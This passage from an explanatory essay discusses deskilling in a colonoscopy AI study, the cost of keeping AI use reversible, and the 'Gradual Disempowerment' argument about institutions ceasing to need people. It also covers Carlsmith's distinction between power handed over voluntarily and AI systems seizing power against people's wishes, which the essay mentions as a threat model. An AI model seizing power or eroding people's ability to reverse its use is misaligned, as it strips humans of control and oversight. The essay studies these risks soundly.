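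The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who used AI with doctors who didn't, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors were much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Unless AI made them worse even while they were using it, this suggests that tiredness or a different mix of patients explains part of the fall. The study also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

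If the effect is real, a hospital that switched off a faulty system would have worse doctors than before it bought the system. It could protect itself by having each doctor do some examinations without help, much as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. But the doctor might miss something the system would have caught, so preserving the hospital's ability to stop using the system would put patients at risk. Any alternative that is worse than the system under normal conditions is hard to justify keeping for the same reason, yet reversible use is safe only while somebody maintains the means to reverse it.

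*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to whole societies. It claims that institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems could fill all of these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted.

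This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company benefits from replacing its staff with cheaper and better AI systems, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. As companies run by AI pay a larger share of taxes, the government depends more on them and less on its citizens' work. The companies can then press for laws that suit them, including weaker limits on AI. Kulveit and his co-authors think the economy, politics and culture would push one another in the same direction, so people couldn't easily use one to correct the others. They compare a government that depends less on its citizens to states that live on oil money, some of which largely ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

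Carlsmith would not count this as a loss of control in his sense, because people would have handed over power voluntarily. He agrees that the result could still be bad, but thinks writers on alignment have too often confused it with the danger of AI systems that seize power against people's wishes. His picture of the future also suggests that if everyone had honest and very capable AI advisers, people could see what was happening while they still had votes, property and courts, and could ask for help designing laws to prevent it. Institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners.

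The reply is strongest where people already have secure political rights. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But advisers can't make competitors agree to slow down, and people who see a danger may still be unable to stop it. Pensioners also live among working people who expect to grow old, and Norway still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and police its streets. A government that used AI systems for that work as well would not need human officials or police.
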